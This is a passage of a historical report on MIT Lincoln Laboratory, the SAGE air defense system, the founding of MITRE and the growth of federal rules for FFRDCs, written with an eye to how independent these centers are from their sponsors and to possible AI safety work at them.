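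MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that defense officials received the study well and does not mention the Air Force's resistance. Zacharias, however, remembered air defense being sold to Truman "over the dead body of the air force" (quoted in Holbrow).

Scientists at a military laboratory had reached a conclusion their sponsor disliked, and the government acted on it. The laboratory kept its contract, which is good evidence that it was technically independent. But the Summer Study went beyond technical advice. Scientists were well placed to estimate how many bombers a radar network would help to stop, while whether to fund radars or bombers was a political decision. Berkner had gone around the agency responsible for advising on that decision.

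Holbrow thinks the scientists were right, because they saw possibilities that Air Force staff lacked the technical knowledge to see. The Air Force's position also had some merit, since defenses that destroyed 70 percent of a raid would still let 30 percent of the bombers through, each perhaps carrying an atomic bomb. Supporters of the line replied that several hours' warning would make civil defense useful, and some believed that a good defense would reduce the pressure to strike first.

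The dispute hurt the scientists personally. In May 1953 *Fortune* magazine published an anonymous article, based on information from Air Force leaders, that accused Zacharias, Oppenheimer and two colleagues of taking over the study to weaken the bomber force. McMullen notes that no other source confirmed its account of their motives. Officials questioned all four men about the study at the 1954 hearings that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The laboratory's contract gave it some protection, but individual scientists still depended on the government for access to secret work.

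### The rivalry with Michigan

The Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force that would have to use Lincoln's new system, preferred the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS), which the University of Michigan proposed in September 1952. ADIS was based on British equipment that gave radar controllers better displays. Project Charles had rejected the British system because it served only one radar or a group of radars close together, a limit Michigan planned to overcome by sending the data electronically between sites. ADIS would leave control of the battle with about 25 local centers, while Lincoln wanted to concentrate it in fewer than ten.

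General Benjamin Chidlaw, head of the Air Defense Command, wanted a system ready by 1955 and thought Lincoln's was too far off. The historian Volmar (2019) argues in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that officers also found Michigan easier to deal with. Michigan worked with the Air Force's electronics laboratory at Rome, New York, through normal channels. Lincoln's contract ran through the Cambridge Research Laboratory, which was a research center and could not properly supervise such large sums. Officers at the Air Defense Command therefore had trouble finding out what Lincoln was doing or how far it had got.

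Ivan Getting, an engineer with long ties to MIT, had met this distrust when he led a review of the Air Force's air defense research that spring. He reported that officers often said the service "cannot count on Project Lincoln because we cannot tell them what to do" (quoted in Volmar). He thought they were wrong. He estimated that Lincoln had about as many professional staff as the rest of the Air Force's air defense research, and he believed they would not have worked for the service under any other arrangement. He also recommended closing the Rome laboratory and moving its people to Hanscom Field, but there is no sign that the Air Force acted on this.

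General Earle Partridge, who ran the Air Force's research command, was responsible for choosing between the two systems. Early in 1953 he asked MIT to cooperate with Michigan, and asked the Air Defense Command to consider Lincoln's plan objectively. In May he told Chidlaw that the Air Force would support Lincoln alone, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here", and Michigan lost all its support.

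Chidlaw was right about the schedule, since Lincoln's system did not enter service until 1958, but that does not show that ADIS would have been ready by 1955 or worked better. Volmar observes that Lincoln's harsh criticisms of ADIS later came close to describing the problems of Lincoln's own system. Lincoln was competing with Michigan, so it could not give the Air Force disinterested advice about ADIS. Today's rules against organizational conflicts of interest address such conflicts, but they would be hard to apply to a laboratory whose sponsor wanted it both to invent a system and to judge the alternatives.

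### Building SAGE

In 1954 the Air Force renamed Lincoln's design the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Lincoln and IBM developed a production version of Whirlwind. The computers worked in pairs, so one could take over if the other failed. Each pair weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes. MIT did not want Lincoln to grow any larger, so the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, took on much of the programming. RAND's SAGE division soon outgrew the rest of RAND and became a separate company.

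The computers sat in direction centers, large blockhouses that each controlled the air defense of one region. Each combat center supervised several regions. The number of sites kept changing, partly because engineers found that each computer could handle more radars than expected and partly because money was short.

| Plan | Direction centers | Combat centers | Expected completion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
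| January 1954 | 46 | None | January 1961 |
| March 1955 | 32 | 8 | November 1960 |
| End of 1958 | 29 | 7 | July 1963 |

The first region, centered on New York, became operational on 26 June 1958, almost eighteen months later than planned in 1954. By Volmar's count, the Air Force eventually built 22 direction centers, three of them with a combat center attached. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 24 direction centers and three combat centers, which matches the number of production pairs IBM made and may include some used elsewhere.

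In 1956 Lincoln told the Air Force that the computers it had designed, which were already in production, could follow only about 100 aircraft at once, a quarter of the number specified, and needed a memory eight times as large. The Air Force agreed to the larger memory, but the early machines would need expensive alterations, which gave officials who wanted to slow the program a good argument. Lincoln still recommended the faster of two proposed schedules, as did IBM. Lincoln's disclosure of the shortfall is a better example of technical independence than the Summer Study, because it concerned the laboratory's own area of expertise and made its project harder to defend.

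Supervision of the program remained poor. Volmar describes a failed contract negotiation in 1954 that nearly caused a scandal, and a 1956 report by the Air Force's inspector general that almost led to the research command losing SAGE. MIT was increasingly unsure that a university laboratory should put an operational system into service. In 1958 it handed the work of integrating SAGE to a new company, MITRE.

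The exact cost of SAGE is uncertain. In 1954 the Air Defense Command estimated that 46 direction centers would cost $1.128 billion. Volmar gives an estimated total of $11 billion for the whole project and says it was costing $2 billion a year by 1962. The later figures probably cover much more than the centers, so overspending probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Telephone service alone was expected to cost $148 million a year.

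### How well SAGE would have defended the country

SAGE could not stop a ballistic missile, and missiles could easily destroy its above-ground centers before any bombers arrived. The Air Force planned to replace some of the centers with underground ones but suspended the program in late 1959. The Soviet Union invested in missiles and never built the huge bomber force Americans had feared. Five SAGE centers had already shut by 1963, when the last one opened, and only six remained in use until 1983.

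The sponsor's own officers had partly foreseen the change and seen the danger of preparing for the wrong threat. In October 1952 Chidlaw suggested redirecting the automated system toward defense against ballistic missiles and using Michigan's system against bombers. Nobody then had a practical way to shoot down a missile, so his advice would not have produced a working missile defense in the 1950s.

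Historians generally doubt that SAGE would have worked well even against bombers. Paul Edwards, whose judgment Volmar quotes and largely shares, called its military potential "minimal". He argued that an enemy could have jammed it easily and that the Air Force manipulated tests to hide its flaws. SAGE was never tested in war. Volmar writes that the Soviet Union did not build more bombers because long-range bombers were expensive and it lacked bases near the United States. This is a simpler explanation than deterrence by SAGE, which the system's defenders could argue also played a part.

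The benefits to computing are much better established. IBM sold its first commercial computer with magnetic-core memory in 1955, and almost all computers used such memory until 1974. SAGE also trained many of the country's first programmers and helped IBM become the world's largest computer manufacturer. Thomas Hughes, a historian of large technical systems, compared SAGE to the Erie Canal, which had trained American engineers in the early nineteenth century. Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith, who wrote the standard history of Whirlwind, presented Whirlwind as a model of research and development, though their history began as a commission from MITRE.

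Volmar objects that these benefits became a justification for SAGE only afterwards. The Air Force did not pay for it to create a computer industry, and nobody could have predicted most of the results in 1950. If that had been the aim, the government could have supported computer research without building concrete blockhouses across the country. The objection is strong against SAGE as a defense program but weaker against Lincoln Laboratory, whose engineers had built a working real-time air defense system within about two years of the laboratory's founding, although manufacturers had thought the idea absurd.

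## 1958 onward: MITRE splits from Lincoln Laboratory

Lincoln's contract covered only the data-processing part of SAGE. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, was responsible for communications, and other companies built the fighters and missiles. In 1950 Valley's committee had assumed that the computer's instructions would reach a pilot by radio. A few years later aircraft were so fast that engineers wanted the computer to fly them until just before the attack, and the new Bomarc missile had no pilot. Lincoln could not finish the SAGE programs without precise data on each weapon.

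The people in charge of the weapons were slow to help. Adapting a missile to SAGE could mean undoing finished work for a system many of them doubted. The Army did not want its Nike missiles to take orders from an Air Force computer. The Air Force could settle disputes among its own programs, but only if someone told it how each choice would affect the rest of the system. Murphy (1972), in *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation*, argues that only Lincoln's SAGE engineers could give that advice. MITRE supported his research but left the opinions to him. Kent Redmond commented on every chapter and later wrote the main published history, *From Whirlwind to MITRE* (2000), with Thomas Smith, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

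### Why MIT refused the work

Lincoln's managers were divided. Forrester, who led the computer division until 1956, wanted the laboratory to hand SAGE over after the first few sites, partly for practical reasons. Lincoln was not supposed to grow, and some managers hoped to work on missile defense instead. In September 1956 Lincoln's steering committee voted seven to five against taking on the integration work, even assuming the Air Force would supply all the necessary money and authority.

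Robert Everett, Forrester's successor, disagreed. He argued in June 1957 that researchers would lose their influence on air defense if they gave up systems engineering, and that systems engineering would stagnate without research alongside it. His side prevailed, and in August Lincoln offered to take the job. But Killian, still MIT's president, had indicated that if Lincoln took it, MIT would give up the laboratory or at least share it with other universities.

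In January 1958, Julius Stratton, RLE's first director and by then acting president of MIT, explained MIT's position to James Douglas, the secretary of the Air Force. He said that the officers in charge would have no real choice but to approve MIT's recommendations as adviser, so companies would see MIT as giving the orders. "This cannot be a comfortable position for an educational institution," he added.

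Murphy also gives less high-minded reasons. The companies that would resent MIT's power also hired its graduates, and SAGE had already strained MIT's relations with AT&T. MIT's leaders would have had to keep lobbying the government for Lincoln's designs. Stratton's point about authority is a good one, but it does not make such work unsuitable for every university. Johns Hopkins, for example, had helped get the proximity fuze into mass production and was still running APL for the Navy.

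### The alternatives

The Air Force had no team of its own that knew SAGE well enough. In July 1957 it set up an integration office at Hanscom Field under a colonel, who could coordinate the commands involved but not overrule them. The office still needed a technical adviser.

Air Force planners' first choice was Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, but AT&T would only help, not take primary responsibility. They also considered the System Development Corporation (SDC), the programming company that had split from RAND in 1956. SDC could analyze an operation and program a computer for it, but it lacked systems engineers and thought the job was much smaller than Lincoln did. The Air Force's research command had never managed to control Lincoln, and Murphy suspects the command liked SDC mainly because it looked easier to control. One of the command's colonels wrote that if Lincoln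 took the job, it would be subject to "day-to-day direction".

In October 1957 the command turned to manufacturers. About thirteen companies sent representatives to a meeting, and a selection board recommended the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Douglas reportedly rejected the choice out of hand. According to rumors at the time, RCA's competitors were unwilling to work under it and share their trade secrets. RCA's managers had supposedly lost enthusiasm too, after learning that the contract would bar the company from supplying hardware for the air defense system. Even if the rumors were false, a manufacturer had little reason to want a job that required it to give up sales to win its rivals' trust.

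At their January meeting, Douglas and Stratton agreed to move the SAGE engineers into a new organization. This would let the Air Force keep the team and relieve MIT of the responsibility.

### A company without owners

James McCormack, an MIT vice-president and retired general, first looked for corporate backers. He met representatives of AT&T, DuPont, Standard Oil of New Jersey and several other companies in New York in May 1958, but they showed little interest. MIT then copied the RAND Corporation's structure, which the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither had designed ten years earlier. Instead of shareholders, it had members who elected the trustees, and at MITRE the members and trustees were the same people. McCormack and a colleague incorporated MITRE in Delaware on 21 July 1958. Its charter at first allowed it to work only for the federal government.

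Gaither became chairman, and Clair Halligan came from Bell Laboratories as president. Of the first ten trustees, four had ties to MIT, four to RAND or SDC, and one to both. The founders denied that the name MITRE referred to MIT and pointed to dictionary meanings such as a carpenter's miter joint. Some Lincoln staff, unsure whether to move to the new company, suggested that the name meant "Must I Trust Robert Everett?" Stratton wanted no public association with the company and would have preferred another name.

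Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, had doubts about nonprofit corporations like RAND. According to McCormack, he thought that RAND "seemed to grow forever in cost and range of interests" and that the Air Force was not wise enough to control it. Such a company had no owners, so only its trustees and customers could restrain it.

MIT temporarily held the first contract and subcontracted the work to MITRE. MIT had asked for a fee of 14 percent on top of costs and settled for 10, but the Air Force's research command then offered only 6, while promising to reimburse more of MITRE's expenses directly. The cut from 10 to 6 percent amounted to about half a million dollars. McCormack warned that the result would be "a captive organization". He thought control mattered more than the money, because MITRE could spend a fee as it liked, while officers would review every reimbursed expense.

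MITRE could not hold out for better terms because its future staff were losing confidence in it, while the Air Force was still getting its engineering from Lincoln and could wait. The two sides compromised on 10 percent of the first $5 million and a lower rate on the rest, and MIT signed a contract worth an estimated $12.98 million on 31 December. The next day, 485 Lincoln employees moved to MITRE, 193 of them professional staff. Two groups from the computer division, which worked on new computers and vacuum tubes, stayed at Lincoln.

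MITRE received its first direct Air Force contract in August 1959. Its main tasks included connecting five types of fighter and two versions of the Bomarc to SAGE, according to an early planning document that MITRE (2019) has put online.

### Separating research from systems engineering

Everett and his deputy, John Jacobs, wanted MITRE to do more than systems engineering. In February 1958 they estimated that the new company would need 690 people, including 100 for basic research and another 100 to develop systems and components. They argued that a systems group without its own component work would soon be helpless in dealing with suppliers who knew more than it did. They also expected Lincoln and MITRE each to rebuild whatever it lost in the split.

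General Kenneth Bergquist, who took over the integration office that spring, would not let MITRE budget for such research. In his terms to the Air Force, Stratton asked only for research that directly supported the engineering or the staff's professional development, which was less than Everett wanted. MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory have both lasted, but this is little evidence for or against Everett's claim, since either might have done better work if they had stayed together.

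The split had a clearer effect on the engineers' independence. Lincoln had been able to bypass the research command because MIT's president could appeal directly to the secretary of the Air Force. MITRE had nobody of that standing behind it. Between 1960 and 1963 the Air Force tightened its supervision until staff complained of working in a "goldfish bowl". The Air Force assigned them to troubleshoot systems they had not designed, including some whose basic concept they disagreed with, and let them know that their views were not always welcome. Murphy plainly admired the engineers, and Air Force officers might have described the same events as ordinary management of a contractor. But his account suggests that much of Lincoln's freedom had come from MIT's prestige, which MITRE's non-profit charter could not replace.

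### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

The Air Force had tried a profit-making adviser for its ballistic missiles. In 1954 it believed that neither industry nor its own staff had the competence to manage such a program, according to a declassified document from the NRO, the US spy satellite agency. It therefore relied on a group of scientists and engineers inside the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation. Co-founder Simon Ramo told NASA in a 1999 interview that defense officials had asked the company to drop all its other plans and help assess the Soviet missile threat.

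Ramo-Wooldridge advised the Air Force office that managed the missile contractors, but it also wanted to build missile hardware itself, so it could recommend specifications that suited its own products. In 1958 the company moved the advisory work to a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, but the profits still went to the same owners. Members of Congress increasingly felt that no profit-making company should have such a privileged position. In June 1960 the Air Force's missile engineering work passed to the Aerospace Corporation, a new non-profit company on the RAND model.

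Murphy leaves open whether Ramo-Wooldridge ever abused its position. Suspicion alone can stop companies from sharing what they know, so the argument for a separate adviser does not depend on proof of abuse. His account of Analytic Services, another non-profit of the period, illustrates this. It began as a study group for the Air Force inside a small consulting firm, and manufacturers willingly lent the group their technical secrets. Then Melpar, which made test equipment and other hardware, bought the firm. It soon became clear that the group could not function unless it left Melpar.

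This case comes close to a controlled comparison because the group kept its main purpose when its owner changed. But the consulting firm was also a private business. Manufacturers seem to have cared whether the adviser's owner made competing products, and a commercial firm can also promise not to make any.

The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, takes this view today. According to Gallo, it argues that a 2009 law on weapons purchasing has led to many commercial systems engineering firms that are independent and free of conflicts of interest. The council's members would gain if work moved from FFRDCs to companies. The Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, agreed in 2016 that companies could by then provide most of the technical services, but thought the need to avoid conflicts of interest, protect confidential information and draw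 on long experience was often still a good reason to use an FFRDC.

### Conflicts that remain in a non-profit

Everett and Jacobs insisted from the beginning that MITRE be permanent, because good engineers would not leave Lincoln for an organization that would close when SAGE was finished. They were probably right about recruitment. But even without shareholders, MITRE needed new work within about five years to keep paying salaries, and finding it was a major topic at trustees' meetings throughout 1959. An adviser that depends on new government work has a reason to conclude that the government needs another large system, as well as the usual reluctance to offend a sponsor. This is a reason to expect less of non-profit status but not to replace it, because commercial advisers have the same incentives.

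MITRE's engineers also had a stake in their ideas, as Lincoln had when it criticized Michigan's rival system. Murphy regards the MITRE engineers' complete confidence in SAGE as a qualification for the job, since other engineers had doubts. But removing the profit motive does not prevent this kind of bias, and an agency that wants an impartial judgment of a system needs some advisers who did not build it.

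Trustees can have interests of their own. The first board included a director of AT&T, which was heavily involved in SAGE, and the head of Sprague Electric. MITRE still recruits trustees from industry. In September 2026 it appointed Jonathan Moneymaker, who had been chief executive of the defense contractor BlueHalo and had run Boeing's intelligence systems group (Jamison, 2026, *Jonathan Moneymaker Joins MITRE Board of Trustees*). Trustees from industry know the business MITRE has to judge, but their other positions and investments need watching.

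Non-profit status did not end disputes over money either. Five years after Aerospace's founding, a House subcommittee held four days of hearings on the corporation's finances and management, recorded in the House Committee on Armed Services' *The Aerospace Corporation* (1965).

### MITRE in 2026

MITRE now runs six FFRDCs, more than any other operator. Gallo's spending figures below cover federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024.

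| Center | Sponsor | $ million |
|---|---|---:|
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department | 1,431.7 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Social Security | 281.2 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | 250.3 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | 248.8 |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | 163.8 |
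| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | National Institute of Standards and Technology | 23.6 |
| Total | | 2,399.4 |

Aerospace runs only one center, which serves the Defense Department and spent $1.31 billion. MIT and the SAGE engineers wanted MITRE to have several customers so that none could control it completely, and to some extent this has happened. But the Defense Department still accounts for 60 percent of the total, and all six of its centers depend on the federal government.

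The company has also moved well beyond air defense. *MITRE Corporation*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com, describes work for civil aviation authorities other than the Federal Aviation Administration. MITRE's *Our Story* lists public-interest projects such as a telehealth system for rural patients, assistive technology, and support for first responders after the September 11 attacks. *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Peters, MITRE's chief executive, called in July 2026 for the country's scientific institutions to reorganize around specific national problems. His position is reasonable, but it would also favor companies like MITRE.

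In April 2025 MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 people, just under 5 percent of a workforce that FFXnow puts at 9,400. It was one of the largest cuts among 13 contractors that gave notice of layoffs in Virginia and Maryland, according to Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) reports that the Trump administration had announced the cancellation of more than $28 million in MITRE contracts. That is only about 1 percent of what the six centers spend in a year, so MITRE had probably lost other work. A spokesperson blamed lost or canceled contracts but would not give details. MITRE's several federal sponsors gave it limited protection, because the administration was cutting contracts across many agencies at once.

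## 1962–1993: the contract form becomes federal rules

The founders of MITRE and Aerospace chose the RAND model, though no federal rule required it. Agencies negotiated separately with each center to settle questions such as who owned the assets and who could see the results. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress, counts 23 federal research centers in 1950 and 66 in 1962, of which the Defense Department sponsored 43.

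This growth brought complaints from industry. In June 1960 a statement in the Congressional Record described the centers as nationalized industry that competed with private companies while subsidized and untaxed. The Office of Technology Assessment concedes that the charge is hard to refute entirely, because the government had set up the centers to do research without market pressure.

### The Bell Report

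President John F. Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review how the government contracted for research. The heads of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the National Science Foundation took part, along with the chairman of the Civil Service Commission and the president's science adviser. Kennedy approved their report and sent it to Congress on 30 April 1962.

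The Bell Report held that the government must never contract out the management and control of its research. Full-time officials who answered to the president and Congress had to decide what work to do, who should do it and how much to spend, and then judge the results. Contractors could still do most of the research. *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (Lofgren, 2021) notes that the report supported relying heavily on private contractors but also demanded sufficient competence inside the government.

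That competence depended on pay. In *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Kennedy (1962) urged Congress to bring federal salaries closer to private ones, arguing that the government could not otherwise keep enough first-class scientists and engineers. The agency heads stood to gain from better pay for their staff, but their concern was reasonable. Contract centers had deliberately paid more than the civil service, so government officials sometimes worked beside contractors who earned much more for similar work.

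A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) agreed with most of the report's conclusions that September. In 1963 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held six days of hearings, which covered the responses of the Defense Department and NASA.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit center founded in 1956, shows why the line between officials and contractors mattered. The institute supplied scientists to a Pentagon group that assessed the armed services' competing claims for their weapons. The same man was both director of the institute's division for this work and the government group's director of research, so it was unclear whether the government or its contractor was responsible for a finished study.

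Late in 1962 the two sides abolished these double posts, and the government group's review board withdrew from the institute's daily work. Many officers objected that they would lose control of the studies and that civilian experts would gain influence over weapons decisions. A revised arrangement returned some control to the group, but the institute's division moved out of the Pentagon. The Bell Report's principle would also have ruled out Tuve's wartime double role in the fuze program.

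### A name and a definition in 1967

In November 1967 the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated the science agencies, sent them a memorandum that renamed the centers. "Federal contract research centers" became "federally funded research and development centers". Gallo lists the criteria in the memorandum. An FFRDC had to:

- do research or development, or manage it
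- be a separate company or a separate unit of its parent organization
- work under the direction of the federal government
- get at least 70 percent of its funding from the government, usually from one agency
- have a long-term relationship with that agency, of about five years or more
- use facilities that the government mostly owned or had paid for under the contract
- have an average annual budget of at least $500,000.

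Most of these criteria concern the center's dependence on the government. The 70 percent rule excluded any laboratory with a large commercial business, but the memorandum's definition did not require objectivity, ban conflicts of interest or limit competition with companies. Individual contracts could contain such terms, as the Air Force's proposed contract with RCA had.

The Office of Technology Assessment calls the 1967 definition more descriptive than prescriptive. It fit most of the existing centers but not all, and it also fit organizations that were not on the list. In practice, an organization became an FFRDC when an agency declared it one, and this is still largely true. The National Science Foundation keeps the master list but does not decide whether a center qualifies. It adds a center when the head of the sponsoring agency reports having approved it.

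### Protests at MIT and other universities

The memorandum came out as opposition to the Vietnam War was turning students against military research. In the fall of 1967, Students for a Democratic Society organized protests to end Princeton's ties with the Institute for Defense Analyses. Similar protests followed at Columbia and the University of Michigan. In August 1970, a bomb attack on the Army Mathematics Center at the University of Wisconsin killed one researcher and injured three others. The center, which mostly did basic mathematics, came off the FFRDC list afterwards but continued to operate with Army funding.

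MIT had more at stake than most universities because its two large government laboratories, Lincoln and the Instrumentation Laboratory, accounted for about half of its budget. At the Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge, the engineer Charles Stark Draper and his staff designed systems that guide a vehicle by measuring its motion. They had developed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and were working on guidance for the Navy's Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could carry several warheads to separate targets.

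On 4 March 1969, researchers and students at MIT stopped work for a day to discuss the misuse of science. That April, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel to review both laboratories, chaired by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. The panel recommended that MIT keep the laboratories but take on more civilian projects, reduce secrecy, link the laboratories more closely with teaching and set up a standing committee to review their work. Noam Chomsky, a member of the panel, wanted stricter limits on weapons research. He also opposed separating the laboratories from MIT, because the same work would continue elsewhere with less scrutiny.

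In November protesters tried to block the entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory, and police dispersed them. The following May, Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory, by then named after Draper. The laboratory became an independent non-profit company in July 1973. MIT kept Lincoln, which was probably easier to defend. Lincoln was on an Air Force base well away from the campus and mainly developed new technology, while Draper's engineers were preparing a particular missile for use.

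Divesting Draper ended MIT's responsibility for the missile work and its say in it, but did not weaken the military's control. The Navy could go on ordering guidance systems. This was a success for protesters who wanted MIT to stop taking part, but Chomsky's objection proved right for those who wanted less weapons research.

At Lincoln, the Defense Department still set the mission and MIT still employed the staff. The laboratory therefore kept the backing of a powerful university, an advantage MITRE had lost when it split off. The Pounds panel's standing committee could have had much more effect on who controlled the research if MIT had let it reject projects the government wanted. The current regulation gives an operator no power to reject projects this way. A university that dislikes a center's mission can try to negotiate with the sponsor or give up the contract.

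According to the Office of Technology Assessment, universities ran 10 of the Defense Department's 16 FFRDCs in June 1968 but only 2 of its 10 in fiscal 1995, Lincoln and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The change was partly due to protests, and some universities also found secret work hard to reconcile with open inquiry. Many centers also left the list without closing, as APL did. The office's summary dates the peak of 43 defense centers to 1972, but its main text gives 1962, which is much more plausible because there were only 16 in 1968.

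### The 1984 policy letter and the 1990 regulation

By the mid-1970s the Defense Department had fewer than ten FFRDCs left. These centers still had no common rules and no formal protection for their special role. On 4 April 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the president's budget office, issued Policy Letter 84-1, the first government-wide policy on FFRDCs. It covered how agencies should establish, use, review and terminate the centers. In 1990 the office put the letter's principles into the Federal Acquisition Regulation as section 35.017.

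*35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires objectivity, disclosure and freedom from conflicts of interest, none of which were in the 1967 criteria. The current regulation does not include the 70 percent and $500,000 thresholds.

The 1990 text also says the relationship should provide "a quick response capability", which the Office of Technology Assessment thinks may have been the first official statement of this purpose. RAND had settled in California partly so that officials in Washington would not interrupt it with daily requests. Quick response gives the sponsor more control from week to week and can take time from research that the center's staff think important. It was also convenient for the Pentagon, because a new competitive contract took months to award, while an FFRDC could turn to an urgent problem without one.

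### How an agency creates a center

The current regulation requires a sponsor to take these steps before it creates an FFRDC:

1. Verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet the special research need.
2. Publish a notice at least 90 days before issuing the contract and invite comments, unless a law requires the center.
3. Make sure the government has the expertise to evaluate the center's work objectively.
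4. Notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
5. Set up controls to keep costs reasonable.
6. Define the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from work that other organizations should do.
7. Obtain the approval of the agency's head.

The sponsor must also keep its support reasonably steady. The same conditions apply when a sponsor changes the basic purpose of an existing center, so an agency cannot avoid them by turning an energy laboratory into an AI laboratory. The Competition in Contracting Act lets an agency choose the operator without a competition if it can justify the choice, though the sponsors of the Software Engineering Institute and of a 1993 center for the tax service both held competitions.

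Step 3 follows the Bell Report's argument that officials must be able to judge what they buy. But agencies often want an FFRDC when they cannot hire enough experts themselves. An agency with no one who understands how to test a frontier model would have trouble meeting Step 3's requirement, however good the proposed center was.

### Which clauses protect direction and which protect independence

The table gives the main clauses with their numbers in the 1990 text and in the rewrite that agencies began adopting in 2025.

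| Clause | 1990 text | Rewrite | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A need that other sources cannot meet as well | 35.017-2(a) | 35.404(a) | Neither; it protects other suppliers |
| Sponsor's expertise to evaluate the work | 35.017-2(c) | 35.404(c) | Direction |
| Special access to data, people and facilities | 35.017(a)(2) | 35.402(b) | Independence |
| Freedom from conflicts of interest | 35.017(a)(2) | 35.402(c) | Independence |
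| Full disclosure to the sponsor | 35.017(a)(2) | 35.402(c) | Direction |
| Agreements of up to five years | 35.017-1(e) | 35.403(d) | Both |
| Review before renewal | 35.017-4 | 35.407 | Direction |
| No competing with industry | 35.017-1(c)(4) | 35.403(b)(4) | Independence |

Special access protects a center's independence by letting it check a supplier's claims against the supplier's own data. The bans on conflicts of interest and on competing remove commercial reasons to distort its findings. But the bans also make the center more dependent on the government, because a center that cannot sell to industry or bid for ordinary federal contracts has few other sources of work if it displeases its sponsor.

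Disclosure helps the sponsor supervise the center, and the clause makes no exception for unwelcome findings. The center owes this disclosure only to the sponsor. The FFRDC rules do not give a center the right to publish a result or take it to Congress over the sponsor's objection.

A five-year agreement gives staff some security and lets them plan long projects, but the sponsor writes the mission into it and can decline to renew. Before renewal, the sponsor must assess whether it still needs the work, whether other sources could do it, and whether the center is effective, well managed, and able to remain objective and independent. The head of the agency then approves or ends the sponsorship. If the agency withdraws, it must offer the center's other users a chance to take over, and if none does, the center closes.

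The regulation does not require an outside reviewer, so the sponsor judges whether the center is independent of it. The ban on competing for contracts is specific and easy to enforce, but the rules that protect a center from its sponsor are mostly general. A center's independence depends much more on people than on these rules, such as a university president willing to complain or an agency head willing to listen.

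### What the 2025–26 rewrite changed

The council that maintains the acquisition regulation issued a new version of Part 35 on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe's *Federal Acquisition Regulations Revised for R&D and Construction*. It renumbered the FFRDC rules from 35.017 and its subsections to 35.401 through 35.409, and shortened much of the wording. The main requirements stayed. The old and new texts, which Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025) sets side by side, differ in a few places that could matter:

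- The old policy said it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with industry. The new one says a center must not do so.
- The new text spells out that a sponsor must publish at least one notice 90 days or more before the contract action. The old text referred to notice requirements elsewhere in the regulation.
- Both versions let a sponsor decide whether the center may work for outsiders. The old list of possible outside customers included profit-making organizations, and the new list leaves them out.

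The customers listed are only examples, so the list's new wording does not bar a center from taking money from a company. A sponsor that wanted to allow paid work for an AI developer would still be wise to say so in the agreement.

At the end of 2026, the new text is in effect through deviations, which are temporary departures from the regulation that agencies adopt one by one. Nearly all agencies have adopted them. *Part 35* (2026) shows that the official regulation still had the old numbering in March. The council proposed a rewritten Part 35 on 18 September and took comments until 19 October. It has given no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

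### Congress's limits on the Defense Department

Under a law that the regulation repeats, the Defense Department must also send Congress a report and wait 60 days before it spends defense money on running any FFRDC that did not exist before 2 June 1986. The report must describe the center's purpose, mission and scope. The same rule applies to NASA and the Department of Homeland Security when they use defense money.

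A yearly cap limits the total size of the defense centers, and in 1995 Congress set it as a dollar amount. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government usually sets a minimum quality and buys at the lowest price, but it seeks the best quality from an FFRDC, so it uses a ceiling on total spending to limit cost. Funding for the defense centers grew by about 23 percent between fiscal 1985 and 1990 and then began to fall, according to *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In fiscal 1994 the ten centers received about $1.4 billion from the Defense Department.

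The current cap of 6,053 applies to technical staff rather than spending, so a center can pay experts more or buy more equipment without using up its allowance, as long as its sponsor provides the money. Under a spending cap, a center that raised salaries would have to employ fewer people.

The cap strengthens the Defense Department's direction of the centers, mostly at the top of the department. In 1995 the Pentagon's research and engineering office divided the allowance among the centers, and each sponsor decided how to use its share. Other defense offices that wanted a center's help had to bring their own money and persuade the sponsor to accept the task. Because demand exceeded the cap, officials had to choose which work mattered most, and centers had less to gain from inventing new projects. The cap does not protect unwelcome findings, and a center that annoyed the department could in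 principle lose part of its allowance. Work for civilian agencies does not count toward the cap, which gives an organization like MITRE a reason to expand there.

Since 1993 Congress has also barred the department each year from establishing new FFRDCs. The last one the department created before 1995 was the Army's Institute for Advanced Technology, which became an FFRDC in fiscal 1991 and lost that status in November 1993. The department has ten centers today, the same number as in 1995.

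The ban does not apply to civilian agencies such as the Commerce Department. For AI safety work, the Defense Department would have to use an existing center whose mission covered the work, set up a UARC, or persuade Congress to make an exception.

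## 1993–2026: how government direction and independence have worked in practice

The regulation leaves each sponsor to judge whether its center is effective and independent. Outside reviewers have often found that sponsors did this badly. The Defense and Homeland Security departments knew too little about how well their centers worked. Critics complained that the Energy Department interfered too much in its laboratories, even though some of them had serious safety and security failures.

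### Conflicts of interest and special access

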